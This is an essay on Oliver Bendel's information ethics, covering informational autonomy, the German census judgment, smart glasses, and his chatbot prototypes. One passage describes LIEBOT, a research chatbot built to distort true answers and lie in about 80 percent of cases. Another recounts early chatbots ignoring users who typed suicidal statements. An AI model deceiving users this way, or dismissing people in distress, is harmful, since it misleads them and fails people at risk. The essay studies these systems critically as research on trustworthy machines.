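# Oliver Bendel's information ethics and its bearing on AI governance

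## What Bendel means by information ethics

Oliver Bendel is a philosopher of technology and a professor of information systems at the School of Business of the FHNW, a university of applied sciences in north-western Switzerland. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's short biography of him (*Kurzbiografie*, 2019), he studied philosophy, German studies and information science, earned a doctorate in information systems, and had published more than 300 specialist works since 1998. He also builds some of the machines he writes about, including a prototype chatbot that systematically tells lies, which appears in *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, a list on his platform Robophilosophy.

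Information ethics, in German *Informationsethik*, is the part of applied ethics that deals with the internet, the management of information and the use of computers. In *Informationsethik*, the philosopher Rafael Capurro (2004) dates the name to about the early 1980s, when computers were spreading in bibliographic work and people began to ask who should have online access to scientific documents. The internet widened the field in the 1990s. Bendel came to it later and has done much of his work in the field through dictionary entries, an unusual form.

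He began an online glossary, the "small lexicon of information ethics", in 2012. By June 2014 it held about 180 terms, and a Swiss trade platform had started to reprint them one by one, as the FHNW reported in *Das KLEINE LEXIKON DER INFORMATIONSETHIK auf ictk.ch* (2014). He also began writing for the Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon, a German business encyclopedia, in 2012. His entries there include *Medienethik* (2013), on media ethics. He wrote the entry on information ethics, *Informationsethik* (2013), for a lexicon of information systems edited by others. His first book drawn from these glossaries, *300 Keywords Informationsethik* (2016), expanded their entries and added links between terms. An enlarged second edition followed as *400 Keywords Informationsethik* (2019). He has since used the format for books on digitalisation, social robotics, generative AI and outer space. The book on space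 is his sixth "Keywords" book, according to Robophilosophy's *300 Keywords Space* (2025).

### Ethics and morality

Bendel takes his basic terms from the German philosopher Otfried Höffe. He quotes Höffe's *Lexikon der Ethik* at length in "Informationsethik im Unternehmen" (information ethics in the company), an article from the Swiss publisher Netzmedien (2012). Philosophical ethics, on this account, is a methodical search for universally valid statements about good and just action. It may not settle questions by a final appeal to political or religious authority, or to tradition. Morality, also on this account, consists of the rules of action, standards of value and ideas of meaning that frame how people treat each other, nature and themselves, and no individual can change it at will. Bendel sums up ethics as the scientific study of morality.

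The distinction between ethics and morality has consequences, even though English speakers use "unethical" and "immoral" almost interchangeably. A company with bad habits has a morality of some sort but may have no ethics. Bendel also said in a 2014 interview with Nathalie Baumann that studying ethics does not automatically make a person better.

Following Höffe again, Bendel divides ethics into an empirical and a normative branch. For surveillance at work, one of the topics he lists, an empirical ethicist would record what managers and staff in different firms regard as acceptable monitoring and try to explain where those views came from and what function they have. A normative ethicist would ask whether the monitoring is right, criticise the prevailing view if it is unjustified, and give reasons for a different one. Bendel says the field's core business is to supply reasons that people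 can follow and use.

Bendel also wants to keep religion out of information ethics. He grants that religious ethicists study morality too, but they rely on religious authorities, which in his view leaves them especially open to attack and makes their work unusable for his purposes. It follows directly from Höffe's definition that such work is not philosophical ethics, but it follows less easily that the work is unusable. Höffe excludes authority only as the last word, and a theologian can still offer an argument that an atheist can check. Capurro, for example, borrows an argument about facing up to the risks of freedom from the theologian Karl Rahner, without asking readers to share Rahner's faith. The best argument for Bendel's position is probably a practical one, though he doesn't make it himself. A firm whose staff and customers hold many faiths, or none, needs reasons that all of them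 can examine.

### The definition and its reach

Bendel has defined information ethics in nearly the same words since 2012. He describes its subject as the morality of, or in, the information society. Information ethicists examine how we behave, and should behave, when we offer and use information and communication technologies and digital media.

In Bendel's definition, "behave" and "should behave" correspond to the empirical and normative branches. "Offer and use" covers companies as well as customers, and in the interview with Baumann he names users, nerds and geeks, and IT companies as moral actors. The word "information" is a little misleading, since he explains that it stands for the technologies, as it does in "information society". A rumour would therefore fall within the field if it spread in a group chat, but not if it spread over a garden fence.

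Bendel includes computer ethics, net ethics and the ethics of new media in information ethics. In *Unternehmensverantwortung im Informationszeitalter* (2015), a Netzwoche article on corporate responsibility, he defines the field more cautiously and includes only part of media ethics, presumably because the rest concerns newspapers and broadcasting. His example for newcomers is Edward Snowden's disclosures about the American intelligence agency NSA, which involve surveillance, privacy and whistleblowing. In the article for Netzmedien he lists more general problems: we accept lower quality, waste time and attention, think and behave more alike, become dependent by abolishing alternatives, lose knowledge and skills, and let friends, staff and customers come to harm. He adds that none of these problems is new, but digital technology changes their scale and kind, and he thinks this change is what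 makes the field interesting.

Bendel knows the list is gloomy. He admits that as an ethicist he often sees the risks first, while as an information systems scholar he also sees the benefits. He wanted his teaching platform to have room for the fun of using the internet.

Bendel goes further in *Die Medizin in der Moral der Informationsgesellschaft* (2012), an article for the magazine IT for Health. He writes that, seen from a certain perspective, information ethics is at the centre of applied ethics, because digital technology has entered every other area. His example is patient monitoring. A "smart" watch can restrict a patient much as an electronic ankle tag restricts an offender, and could be called a kind of handcuff. A camera and a screen let a carer ask questions and give instructions remotely. Medical ethicists have long asked how to protect a patient's autonomy and when others may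 decide for the patient's own good, and the technology raises these questions in a new setting.

The example shows that information ethics and medical ethics depend on each other, which is a weaker claim than the one Bendel draws from it. He concludes that every other area of ethics must come to terms with information ethics, while information ethics can be sufficient to itself. Yet nobody could judge the watch without the notions of autonomy and care that medical ethicists worked out before it existed, and Bendel himself advises each side to learn the other's arguments. A field that touches everything digital also becomes hard to tell apart from ethics in general.

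Capurro acknowledges the same difficulty. He writes that information ethics in the wide sense covers all the questions that digitisation raises, and that the concept is blurred because digitisation is so all-embracing. He therefore gives priority to a narrower sense, the ethics of human communication in digital networks.

The main difference between the two accounts is that Bendel's empirical ethicist describes moralities, while Capurro's describes the structures and power relations that govern how people handle information in different cultures and periods. On the normative side, Bendel looks for a well-founded "ought", whereas Capurro calls his theory emancipatory and wants its practitioners to expose myths about information and hidden contradictions in the dominant ways of speaking about it.

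In practice the two men's approaches can differ little. Both discuss the digital divide between people who have access to the internet and people who do not. Capurro asks whether the net cements existing injustices, and speaks of digital apartheid. Bendel also gets to corporate power, but he starts from a principle. In the Netzwoche article, he says that the divide tends to contradict the principle of justice and then asks whether the big IT companies are widening or closing it.

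Bendel and Capurro differ more over foundations. For Höffe, the ethicist seeks statements that hold universally. Capurro thinks it is a strength of ethics that it can draw on rival approaches, other cultures and other periods, and he expects a long intercultural dialogue. Bendel's approach yields firmer definitions, which suits a lexicon, while Capurro's makes it easier to notice when a definition is based more on one region's habits than on reason.

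### Machine ethics: the head and the screwdriver

Bendel uses "machine ethics" to mean the study of the morality of machines, especially partly or fully autonomous ones such as software agents, drones, trading computers and self-driving cars. In his 2013 article for the magazine ict, *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines"), he sketches how engineers might turn classical moral theories into programs.

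Duty ethics suits a system of ranked rules. If engineers instruct a drone to kill every terrorist but give it a stronger rule against killing civilians, it will turn away when it finds its target in a crowd. Bendel asks whether people will still think that sensible if the terrorist has an aircraft flown into a nuclear power station a week later. Consequentialist ethics suits a formula, and one of Bendel's students devised one that a self-driving car could use in an accident to minimize damage and danger to life. For virtue ethics, Bendel suggests systems that learn exemplary traits, though he doubts that they would always act well.

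With such projects in mind, Bendel calls information ethics essentially a discipline of reflection and machine ethics a discipline of design. In the preface of October 2015, he writes that information ethics requires only thought and some understanding of practical things, whereas in machine ethics one has to pick up the screwdriver at some point. In his lecture slides *KI und Robotik*, Bendel (2018) draws the distinction less sharply, describing machine ethics as a discipline of both reflection and design. This is surely right, since somebody has to decide which rules take priority before anybody programs the drone.

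The other half of the contrast is also open to question. Jessica Heesen (2021), in *Informationsethik*, counts the value-based design of information systems among the concerns of information ethics, and Capurro wants ethical dialogue to be a shaping force, not just an intellectual exercise. A team that decides how long a messaging service keeps its users' messages is designing something, and the moral question concerns the team's conduct, although no moral machine is involved. Bendel's distinction holds if "design" means giving machines rules to act on, but not if it means building technology with moral aims.

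Bendel says one can assign machine ethics to information ethics or regard it as the counterpart of human ethics, the ethics of human conduct. He leans towards the second view, which would be a reason for two books, but he decided to cover machine ethics in detail in the same lexicon because separating the two fields there would have been artificial. The entries support this decision. *Agent*, *Adaptivität* and *Android* all lead to machine ethics, and a chatbot raises questions in both fields, about what it should tell a person in distress and about what its operator does with the conversation.

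Some critics doubt that "morality" is the right word for anything in a machine. Höffe's definitions concern human action, and talk of moral machines may just project human qualities onto devices. Bendel (2021) replies in *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik* that engineers work in the opposite direction, starting from the machine, looking at human morality and trying to translate it into technical means. That is a fair description of how engineers work, but it leaves open whether the result is morality. Bendel's own claim is modest, because in the same book he allows that machines can be moral agents of a very special kind but denies that they feel, suffer or have consciousness.

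### A lexicon by one person

Bendel asks why one person should write a lexicon of ethics, as he has done, in the age of Wikipedia and when specialist lexicons have hundreds of authors. He concedes that there are disadvantages, but answers that everything in his book is consistent and comes from one school, philosophical ethics, and that he can still present different perspectives.

For some purposes, it helps that Bendel wrote the lexicon alone. A reader who follows the links from *Autonomie* to informational autonomy (his term for a person's control over information, including access to it) can expect the words to keep their meaning. In a work with many authors, that would depend on luck and good editing. The consistency also makes the lexicon a useful record of what Bendel himself thinks.

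Bendel's work is less reliable as a guide to the whole field. In the 2016 preface, he says that he concentrates on the German-speaking world, partly for reasons of space and time, and doubts that he could manage a much larger work alone. He adds in the robotics lexicon that one author can hardly cover so wide a field and take account of every new term. In *450 Keywords Digitalisierung*, Bendel (2022) acknowledges that the entries are a selection, which he says draws on years of experience and months of research. Experience helps an author choose well, but a sole author has no colleague to challenge his choices. Readers may send him suggestions for the next edition, and he decides how to use them.

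The missing colleague matters most where Bendel includes a judgement in a definition. The 2016 entry *Anreizsystem* (incentive system) begins neutrally, listing money, holidays, competitions and promotion as ways to motivate staff. Bendel then remarks that a morality dependent on rewards or punishments, as in religious contexts, is generally considered weak. A follower of Kant would agree, but a utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, might accept a reward that makes people behave well, and many believers would reject the description of their faith. Bendel qualifies the point for companies, whose ethics managers do not necessarily aim for employees who act rightly from inner motivation. Still, by writing "generally", he presents as common ground a view that fits his own rejection of religious ethics.

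In the 2016 version of his entry *Agent*, Bendel defined agents as programs that assist with tasks, act autonomously and in pursuit of goals, and show a certain intelligence. He mentioned chatbots as one form and added in brackets that they are usually just adapted full-text search engines, which was a reasonable description of the bots on company websites at the time. The 2021 and 2022 versions omit this remark but keep his warning that such agents can tell untruths, injure a person's dignity and fail as a conversation partner in an emergency.

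## Informational autonomy, privacy and self-defence

Immanuel Kant was among those who shaped the philosophical concept of autonomy. Information ethicists are mainly interested in informational autonomy, as Bendel writes in the 2016 edition of his lexicon. His 2015 Netzwoche article on corporate responsibility says that people have informational autonomy when they can access information independently, make their own decisions about the spread of their statements and images, and inspect the data about themselves and adjust it where necessary.

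### Access, control and correction

Bendel calls informational autonomy a possibility, so it depends on what people can actually do. A woman with a legal right to see her file still lacks some informational autonomy if the company sends it in a format she can't open.

Informational autonomy differs from privacy because it includes the power to access information. A hermit about whom no company stores data has plenty of privacy, but he has little informational autonomy if he lacks a library or an internet connection. Bendel also uses "information justice" for questions of access to information and technology, but he doesn't say how it relates to informational autonomy. Presumably autonomy concerns what one person can do, while justice concerns how a society distributes access.

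The power over statements and images concerns their spread. Bendel probably uses the German phrase *eigene Abbildungen* to mean pictures that show a person, though it could also cover pictures the person has taken. In the lexicon entry on archives, he refers to the right to one's own image, which in German law protects the person in the picture.

Bendel describes the power over data with the verb *anpassen* (to adjust), which is looser than "correct". Someone whose credit file lists a debt she has paid should be able to change the entry, but Bendel presumably doesn't want to let someone who still owes the money do the same. The definition doesn't mention deletion, although Bendel later counts demanding deletion among the ways to defend informational autonomy.

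These powers can conflict when two people have an interest in the same information. Bendel notes in the entry on archives that electronic archives can hold forum discussions, chats and blog posts, and projects such as the Internet Archive preserve parts of the web. He names breaches of copyright and of the right to one's own image as a problem. Suppose a historian wants to read an old forum in which a teenager wrote about her depression under her own name. The historian relies on access and the writer on control, and both belong to informational autonomy. A customer's review of a plumber causes a similar difficulty because it is both the customer's statement and data about the plumber.

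Bendel's definition doesn't rank the powers, and a fixed ranking would probably be a mistake. Most people would want a minister's old speech to stay available and a teenager's post to disappear if she asks. The definition helps identify what each side could lose, but somebody still has to weigh those losses against each other.

### The census judgment of 1983

German lawyers have a similar-sounding concept, informational self-determination, which arose from a dispute over a census. A 1982 law required residents, under threat of a fine, to answer questions about their religious affiliation, main source of income, home, job and journey to work. It also allowed officials to correct the civil registers with the answers. Citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions on condition that parliament add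 safeguards. The judgment struck down the comparison with the registers, along with rules that let statistical offices pass individual records to other authorities for administrative purposes.

The judges reasoned that computers now let authorities store personal data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it with other data into an almost complete profile, while the person had no adequate control over its accuracy or use. They argued that people who can't tell what others know about them will act less freely. If people expect officials to record who attends a demonstration, they may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual. The judges concluded that the constitutional protection of personality and human dignity gives each person the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data.

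The words "in principle" limit the right. The judges denied that anyone has absolute control over "their" data, because people live in a community and data about a person also depicts social reality. Legislators may restrict the right to serve an overriding public interest, if they write a clear statute and go no further than necessary. They must also provide safeguards, including duties to notify people, inform them and delete data. These requirements give lawyers a procedure for resolving conflicts between the right and other interests, which Bendel's definition lacks.

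The word "autonomy" does not occur in the judgment, but Kreknin, in *Von den Daten der Person zu den Daten der Figur*, calls it the real centre of the idea behind the right. Bendel's concept still differs from the Court's right because it includes access to information in general, which the Court's right does not guarantee. Roßnagel and Friedewald (2022), in *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung*, list freedom of information separately from privacy and self-determination among the foundations of democratic debate.

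The legal right covers all personal data and includes the decision whether to disclose it at all. If a shop records what a customer buys, Bendel's definition, read literally, lets her inspect and adjust the list but gives her no say in whether the shop compiles it or how the shop uses it. He almost certainly did not mean to leave this out, since he goes on to ask how internet and IT companies use their users' data. Still, the definition applied literally would protect her less than the legal right would.

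The shopping list matters too. The Federal Constitutional Court held that no data is insignificant under automatic processing, because its significance depends on how it can be used and linked. Heesen's *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2017) notes that personal data can include buying habits, the make of a phone and places visited.

The concepts also differ in whom they address. The judges dealt only with a state that demands information from its citizens, while Bendel asks whether companies leave people their autonomy. Albers (2005) writes in *Informationelle Selbstbestimmung* that the right has since influenced the whole German legal order, and that its deficits as a right to decide over data are becoming ever clearer. Courts do not enforce a moral concept, but people can appeal to it where the law does not cover a case or is unsettled, as it is with smart glasses.

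### A passer-by and a pair of smart glasses

Augmented reality lays text and pictures over a view of the world. In his entry on it, Bendel imagines that the wearer of smart glasses sees other people surrounded by a "data cloud" drawn partly from social media. He writes that such displays can violate informational autonomy and the right of personality.

Suppose a woman leaves an addiction clinic as a man wearing such glasses walks past. The camera films her, and software matches her face to a profile and displays her name and employer beside her head.

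Bendel's definition concerns the spread of images, so she has lost control over her image if the glasses send the recording to the manufacturer or the man posts it, but not if it never leaves the glasses. She can't tell whether either has happened. By the reasoning of the 1983 census ruling, that uncertainty is already a harm, since it may keep her from going to the clinic.

She has almost no chance to inspect or adjust the data, because she doesn't know the man and so doesn't know whom to ask. If the software has confused her with somebody else, he may believe what he reads, and she will never learn of it. He can look up information without anyone's help, as the definition requires, but she can't even find out that he has done so.

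She has lost her anonymity too. Bendel defines anonymity as the possibility of remaining unrecognised, or the wish to do so. His entry deals mainly with the internet, where pseudonyms and special software support anonymity. He lists possible equal treatment as one advantage and the difficulty of tracing people who post immoral or illegal things as one drawback. He also mentions a proposal called the "balance of names" without explaining it. It seems to mean that people who name others should give their own names. On that reading, the encounter outside the clinic is unbalanced, because the man can read her name without revealing his own.

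In the same entry, Bendel says that augmented reality can also contribute to personal autonomy, for example by helping disabled people. He writes "personal" rather than "informational", but the two overlap. If the man is blind and the glasses read street signs aloud to him, they give him independent access to information that sighted people already have. The conflict is then between two people's informational autonomy, and it would be wrong to treat his as a mere convenience. Designers can reduce this conflict, though, because reading a street sign does not require knowing a stranger's name.

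Bendel discussed the subject at greater length in *Die Datenbrille aus Sicht der Informationsethik* (Bendel, 2016), an article in the computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum* that analyses the problems and proposes solutions. *Private Nutzung von Smartglasses im öffentlichen Raum* (Schwenke, 2016), a law dissertation, covers privacy by design, electronic consent and methods of anonymising video. Glasses that blurred strangers' faces by default would protect the woman's image and anonymity while still letting the blind man read signs. Electronic consent would suit her less well if she had to carry a device to signal her refusal.

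It is legally uncertain whether the man must tell her what he holds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, exempts private people's purely personal or household activities. Where the exemption applies, he has no duty under the GDPR to tell her. But Hornung and Lurtz (2020), in *Rechtsfragen von Datenbrillen im Gesundheitsbereich*, conclude that the exemption usually does not cover private wearers of smart glasses.

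In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, lawyers at the firm Noerr argue for a broader exemption. They say that the purpose of a recording should matter more than the place, and that filming a holiday memory with glasses is no different from filming it with a smartphone. They were responding to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who in July 2026 announced a plan to ban Meta's smart glasses in public spaces. The commissioner objected that wearers can switch on the camera at any time and film others indiscriminately, which infringes the informational self-determination of the people filmed. But even the Noerr lawyers regard targeted recordings of individuals as socially unacceptable, so they would give little support to the man outside the clinic.

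### Informational self-defence

In the Netzwoche article, Bendel writes that informational self-defence may help people who feel exploited and at the mercy of others in daily life or at work. It arises from digital disobedience or in the heat of the moment, and serves to protect informational autonomy and digital identity. In one of his examples, people take smart glasses off the heads of those coming towards them because the glasses might be filming. In others, they stop a Google car whose Street View camera has captured them and demand that the company delete the data, or they use a fake profile on platforms that misuse personal and private data.

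Bendel doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People have a moral claim to informational autonomy and to their digital identity.
2. Companies, and private people who use the companies' devices, sometimes violate that claim.
3. Authorities, courts and the companies themselves often fail to stop the violation in time.
4. People may defend such a claim themselves when nobody else does, if necessary by breaking a rule.
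5. Some rule-breaking in defence of informational autonomy therefore deserves leniency or even impunity, and only the details of a case can show which.

Premises 1 and 2 stay close to Bendel's text. He doesn't state premise 3, but the argument needs it, because otherwise people could complain to the authorities instead. Premise 4 carries over the ordinary idea of self-defence. In the conclusion, only the demand for case-by-case decisions is explicitly his. He leaves open whether mitigating circumstances or even a claim to impunity should apply when somebody causes damage or breaks a rule.

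Leniency and impunity need different justifications. A court that finds mitigating circumstances still holds that the person did wrong, which suits an act in the heat of the moment. Impunity fits better if the act was justified. Digital disobedience sounds like a claim to justification, but many defenders of civil disobedience expect people to accept the penalty as proof of good faith. Bendel doesn't choose between these views, and he gives judges no criteria for deciding a case.

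Bendel borrows the legal concept of self-defence (*Notwehr*), which German criminal law limits to the defence necessary to avert a present and unlawful attack. A person who snatches glasses because they might be filming acts before anyone knows of an attack. Someone who stops a Street View car after it has taken the picture acts too late to prevent the recording, though the company still holds the image. Only the fake profile responds to continuing misuse, and it involves no force. Bendel's examples therefore go beyond the legal concept, which he may intend, since he is writing as an ethicist.

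Proportionality is the strongest objection to taking the glasses. Taking them requires force against a person, while the threat is only a possible recording, and one could first ask the wearer to stop or turn away. The Noerr lawyers point out that bystanders can't always tell whether someone with a smartphone is reading or filming. If the mere possibility of filming justified force, it would also justify taking the phone of anyone who might be filming. The case for taking the glasses is stronger outside the clinic, if the woman can see that the man is filming her and he refuses to stop. It weakens again if he is blind and needs the glasses to find his way.

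Stopping the car puts the driver and other road users at risk, and the driver probably can't delete anything. The demand for deletion breaks no rule and can be sent to the company by letter. Public protest achieved more in Germany than stopping individual cars could have. According to Noerr, outrage led Google to offer extensive opt-outs, and the company blurred entire streets. But Hamburg's commissioner has now ended the automatic blurring of buildings.

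A fake profile seems the easiest form of informational self-defence to justify. It may breach the platform's terms, but it takes nothing from anyone as long as it doesn't use a stolen photograph of a real person or deceive people who rely on it. Stealing a photograph would violate the control over images that informational self-defence is supposed to protect.

A more general objection is that self-defence leaves people to protect themselves from surveillance they can't control. Mareike Lisker raises it in *#FIfFKon2023* (2024), an issue of the German computing and society journal FIfF-Kommunikation, against the demand for "digital maturity", the idea that users should control their own data. Lisker compares users to a woman trying to repair a toaster in a room full of partly hidden cameras, who is expected to control how they film her. Advertisers can also predict things that people have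 never disclosed. If seven out of ten people with white trainers say they like vanilla ice cream best, a company can treat anyone else with white trainers as a likely buyer. The same method can yield guesses about sexuality or mental health, so users would have to control everyone else's data as well as their own.

Lisker does not discuss Bendel, but the argument applies to Bendel's fake profile, since an advertiser hardly needs a person's real name to work out what they will buy. The argument also affects the wider idea of informational autonomy, because a prediction may be damaging even if it contains no error to correct. Roßnagel and Friedewald raise the same doubt about the legal right, asking how far individuals can still exercise it in practice.

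Technology can be designed so that people don't need to defend themselves against it. In the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Lelia Hanslik reports on a study of bystanders, people who may be affected by other people's devices. The study found a realistic potential for privacy violations in Tesla's Sentry Mode, which lets a parked car film its surroundings. Bystanders cannot remove anything from the car to protect themselves, and the jury that awarded Hanslik a student prize for the work could only advise them to cross the road in good time. The study found no realistic potential for such violations in Germany's coronavirus warning app. The jury credited the app's designers, who had considered data protection from the start.

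Bendel partly answers this objection. In Netzwoche he says that IT companies have a responsibility to society for their devices, data centres and handling of data, and also with regard to how customers behave. On this view, the maker of the glasses should consider what a buyer might do to the woman outside the clinic, even though she has no contract with the maker. He says self-defence "perhaps" helps where companies fall short, so he isn't proposing it as a substitute for their duties. But he presents the demand on companies as a wish of consumers and citizens, and he doesn't say there who should make a company comply.

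## Surveillance by chatbots and voice assistants

In the entry on audio in his 2016 lexicon, Bendel writes that more and more audio systems, including loudspeakers with microphones, smart televisions and smart toys, are moving into homes and workplaces and can be used for surveillance. These devices are easier to overlook than smart glasses, which people can see on a stranger's face. Bendel doesn't say who would be listening, but it could be the manufacturer, a hacker or someone else in the household.

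In his entry on agents, Bendel gives a different warning, about untruths, insults and failure in an emergency. His entry on assistants contains neither warning and simply describes them as machines or software that help people, for instance by taking telephone orders, guiding drivers or carrying out searches.

The warning about audio concerns the information a machine collects, while the warning about agents concerns what it says. Either problem can occur without the other. A television can silently record a family quarrel, and a chatbot can insult a customer it has no information about. But a program that is supposed to say the right thing to a desperate person must first detect that the person is desperate. Bendel and his students at the FHNW ran into this problem when they built their own chatbots.

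### GOODBOT and LIEBOT

In 2012, Bendel's team typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into several widely used chatbots. Some replied that the topic didn't interest them, and others kept returning to their usual subject. Bendel recounts this in "Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik" (chatbots as artefacts of machine ethics), his chapter in *Talk with the Bots*, edited by Hug and Pallaver (2018). He doesn't say how many chatbots the team tried or how many failed, so the trial doesn't show how common such failures were.

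In the magazine UnternehmerZeitung, Bendel (2013) then published seven rules for a better chatbot, before anyone had built it:

1. GOODBOT makes clear that it is a machine.
2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps as far as it can.
3. It doesn't hurt the user through its looks, expressions, gestures or words.
4. It doesn't lie, or it makes clear that it is lying.
5. It doesn't moralise, and it indulges in "cyber-hedonism", by which Bendel means that it may be witty and fun.
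6. It isn't a snitch and doesn't evaluate its conversations with the user.
7. After a while, it nudges the user back into reality.

Bendel wanted rule 1, a duty of disclosure, to keep people from drifting into an illusory world. The issue came up again when Google presented Duplex, a program that makes telephone bookings in a human-sounding voice. The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* argues that the questions Duplex raised were predictable and that Google could have followed existing rules. The European Union has since written a similar duty into law.

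Rule 6 addresses surveillance directly. Bendel's reasons are that various parties could misuse the conversations and that users should be safe and feel safe. Taken literally, though, the rule would have made GOODBOT useless, because a program can't notice that someone is in danger without evaluating what they type. Bendel reports in *The GOODBOT Project* (heise, 2016, in English) that the students therefore changed the rule to let the chatbot evaluate conversations, but only to improve its own statements and questions.

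The new wording resembles the principle of purpose limitation in data protection law, but it is so loose that a company training a language model on its customers' conversations could also say that it is improving the model's statements. This looseness hardly mattered for the prototype, because it ran on a single computer without an internet connection.

Three students built GOODBOT in several months. It first asked for the user's name, age, gender, place of residence, situation and interests. It could classify someone as critical based on age and work situation alone. During the conversation it added points for words and sentences on a list, such as "suicide" or "I have lost my job". As the points increased, it moved through three levels. On the lower two it asked further questions and tried to comfort the user, and on the highest it gave an emergency number and asked the user to call.

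Emergency numbers usually work in only one country, so the students designed GOODBOT to find the right one from the user's IP address. Bendel asks whether this would make GOODBOT a spy. His solution was to rank the rules so that privacy normally takes precedence but gives way in an extreme case. He stresses that the developers, not the machine, set this priority.

This exception is easy to defend because looking up a user's country reveals little, and GOODBOT was meant to do this only when a life might be at stake. The questionnaire at the start seems more intrusive because everyone had to answer it, including people who were well.

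GOODBOT could recognise only the signs of distress that its developers had anticipated. A user who wrote about giving away their dog and putting their papers in order would probably have scored zero for distress. Bendel calls for extensive testing before such a system is used where errors could have serious consequences, but he reports no trial with users. He claims only that the project showed such a machine is possible, and the prototype supports that claim.

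In 2016, another student reversed the rule against lying to create LIEBOT, a chatbot that searched the internet for a probably true answer and then distorted it using one of seven strategies, such as negating it or replacing a term. The student set it to lie in about 80 percent of cases. LIEBOT needed no information about its users, so it raises concerns only about what a machine says. Bendel wanted to show that machines can spread falsehoods systematically, and to learn how to build trustworthy ones.

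About 50 people who had asked by email got access to LIEBOT for tests, but Bendel gives no results. On the website Teachtoday, he says the project showed that a systematically lying machine can be as corrosive as a lying person. The evidence he presents shows only that such a machine can be built. To show an effect on trust, he would have needed to measure what the testers believed before and after using LIEBOT.

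### BESTBOT and the camera

GOODBOT would not have detected that a user who typed "I'm fine" was crying. Bendel (2018) proposed in Netzwoche that its successor, BESTBOT, also use the camera in the user's laptop or smartphone. He uses "face recognition" broadly, to cover estimating a person's features as well as identifying the person. BESTBOT was to estimate age, so that it could speak more simply and carefully to a child. It was also to estimate gender, although Bendel warned that this could lead to stereotypes. Finally, it was to read emotions from the face and compare them with the text. If the two agreed, the conversation could continue normally. If they conflicted, the chatbot would have to escalate or calm things down.

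The prototype did include face recognition. In *The Bestbot Project*, a bachelor's thesis at the FHNW, Studer (2018) combined it with text analysis, adapted the seven rules and added five more. According to *The BESTBOT on Mars* (2020), a post on Bendel's platform Robophilosophy, when BESTBOT finds a discrepancy between face and text, it raises it with the user.

Studer concludes that face recognition detects emotions even better than text analysis, because people show their feelings more honestly and with fewer reservations in their faces. The thesis summary doesn't give the number of test users or any error rates for this comparison. The explanation is also doubtful. Bendel notes that some people have a poker face, and others smile out of politeness or frown because the sun is on the screen. A mismatch between face and text may show that something needs explaining, but not which of the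 two reflects the person's feelings.

Studer wants the system to be transparent and to let users confirm what it has concluded about them. The confirmation step supports one part of informational autonomy, the power to adjust data about oneself, because users can reject the conclusion that they are sad. But it doesn't undo the filming. It is also in tension with the purpose of the camera, which is there because people don't always write what they feel, since someone who hides suicidal thoughts in writing can deny them again when asked to confirm.

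### Help at the price of observation

Bendel raises serious objections to his own design. He grants that people also take in and remember each other's faces when they meet, but many strangers may gain access to a machine's records, link them and spread them. Faulty sensors or algorithms may also lead to false conclusions. The user lacks the operator's technology, doesn't know in detail how it works and can't tell where the data goes. This happens at home, at school or in the office, where people usually expect some privacy. Over time, the system could build a personality profile.

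He is harsher about some other uses of face recognition. In "The Uncanny Return of Physiognomy", which he summarises in *Abstracts*, a page on Robophilosophy, he criticises attempts to infer people's character, or their political or sexual orientation, from their faces. He sees these attempts as a return of physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading the inner self from outward appearance. BESTBOT's interpretation of passing expressions is more modest, but a personality profile compiled from thousands of expressions would come closer to what he criticises.

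One of Bendel's safeguards is to let people use a nickname, since he thinks an operator could hardly justify demanding real names. He admits that this has limits, because face recognition can already identify many users from the traces they have left online. He also thinks one can demand that operators explain the analysis rather than merely mention that a camera is present. BESTBOT could give this explanation itself in conversation.

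He expects some operators to reply that users might switch the camera off if they are told about the analysis. That is a reason to tell them, because an operator who expects people to refuse once they understand the analysis can't claim that they have agreed to it.

Bendel leaves the basic conflict open. In Netzwoche, he writes that BESTBOT is promising only if ways are found to stop it from breaking the rule against spying. In his chapter for Hug and Pallaver, he says that this moral machine contains an immoral one. Users may give up a great deal for protection, especially if somebody else gains access to the system. He concludes that such systems need the best possible security, but his main aim was to create the danger in a laboratory so that people could study and discuss it. He adds that companies, governments or users themselves might want to take it out of the laboratory.

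Studer does conclude that the benefits outweigh the additional risks. To support this, one would need to know how many people in distress the camera detects whom text analysis would have missed, and weigh that against the intrusion on everyone else it films. Without such figures, Bendel's reluctance seems better founded, though it gives developers little guidance.

GOODBOT's design suggests a partial solution to the conflict, though Bendel doesn't spell it out. The chatbot was designed to look up the user's IP address only at the highest level of alarm. A developer could treat the camera the same way, leaving it off until the text gives cause for concern and then asking permission to turn it on. This would spare most users from being filmed, but it would miss the person who types "I'm fine" in tears, for whom the camera would be most useful.

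The same trade-off appears in Bendel's work on care robots. He argues that these robots can strengthen patients' personal autonomy by letting them do more without human help, but that the robots' sensors can weaken patients' informational autonomy.

### A visitor in the kitchen

Users could also decide such matters for themselves. Bendel's "morality menu" lets people transfer their moral preferences to a machine by moving sliders on a display. *The Birth of the Morality Menu* describes one that three students built for a chatbot called MOBO, with nine rules of conduct that the user can switch on or off. A switch for the camera or microphone would fit into such a menu, but the owner's settings also affect people who never see the menu.

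Bendel's concept of informational autonomy can be applied to a person recorded by someone else's voice assistant, as in the following example, which is not his. A woman tells a friend over dinner that she wants to leave her job. His voice assistant mistakes a word for its name and sends half a minute of the conversation to the provider, which stores the recording in his account.

She has lost control over how her statement spreads, because she meant it only for her friend and it also reached a company. She can't inspect the recording herself. Her friend may be able to play it back and delete it, but she would first have to learn that it exists and then ask him. If the provider could recognise her voice, it could in principle find the recording for her, but it would then hold a voice profile of somebody who had never signed up. Protecting her anonymity therefore makes it harder for her to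 correct or remove what the provider has stored.

In *Überwachung 2.0*, the introduction to a journal issue on surveillance, Gracev, John and colleagues (2018) ask whether people are simply too comfortable to think about their privacy. That is a fair question for a host with a voice assistant, who gets music and a kitchen timer in return for his data, but a visitor has not agreed to that exchange. Gracev, John and colleagues also mention a student talk that compared Amazon's voice assistant with nineteenth-century domestic servants. Servants overheard guests too, but a guest could see the servant and speak more quietly.

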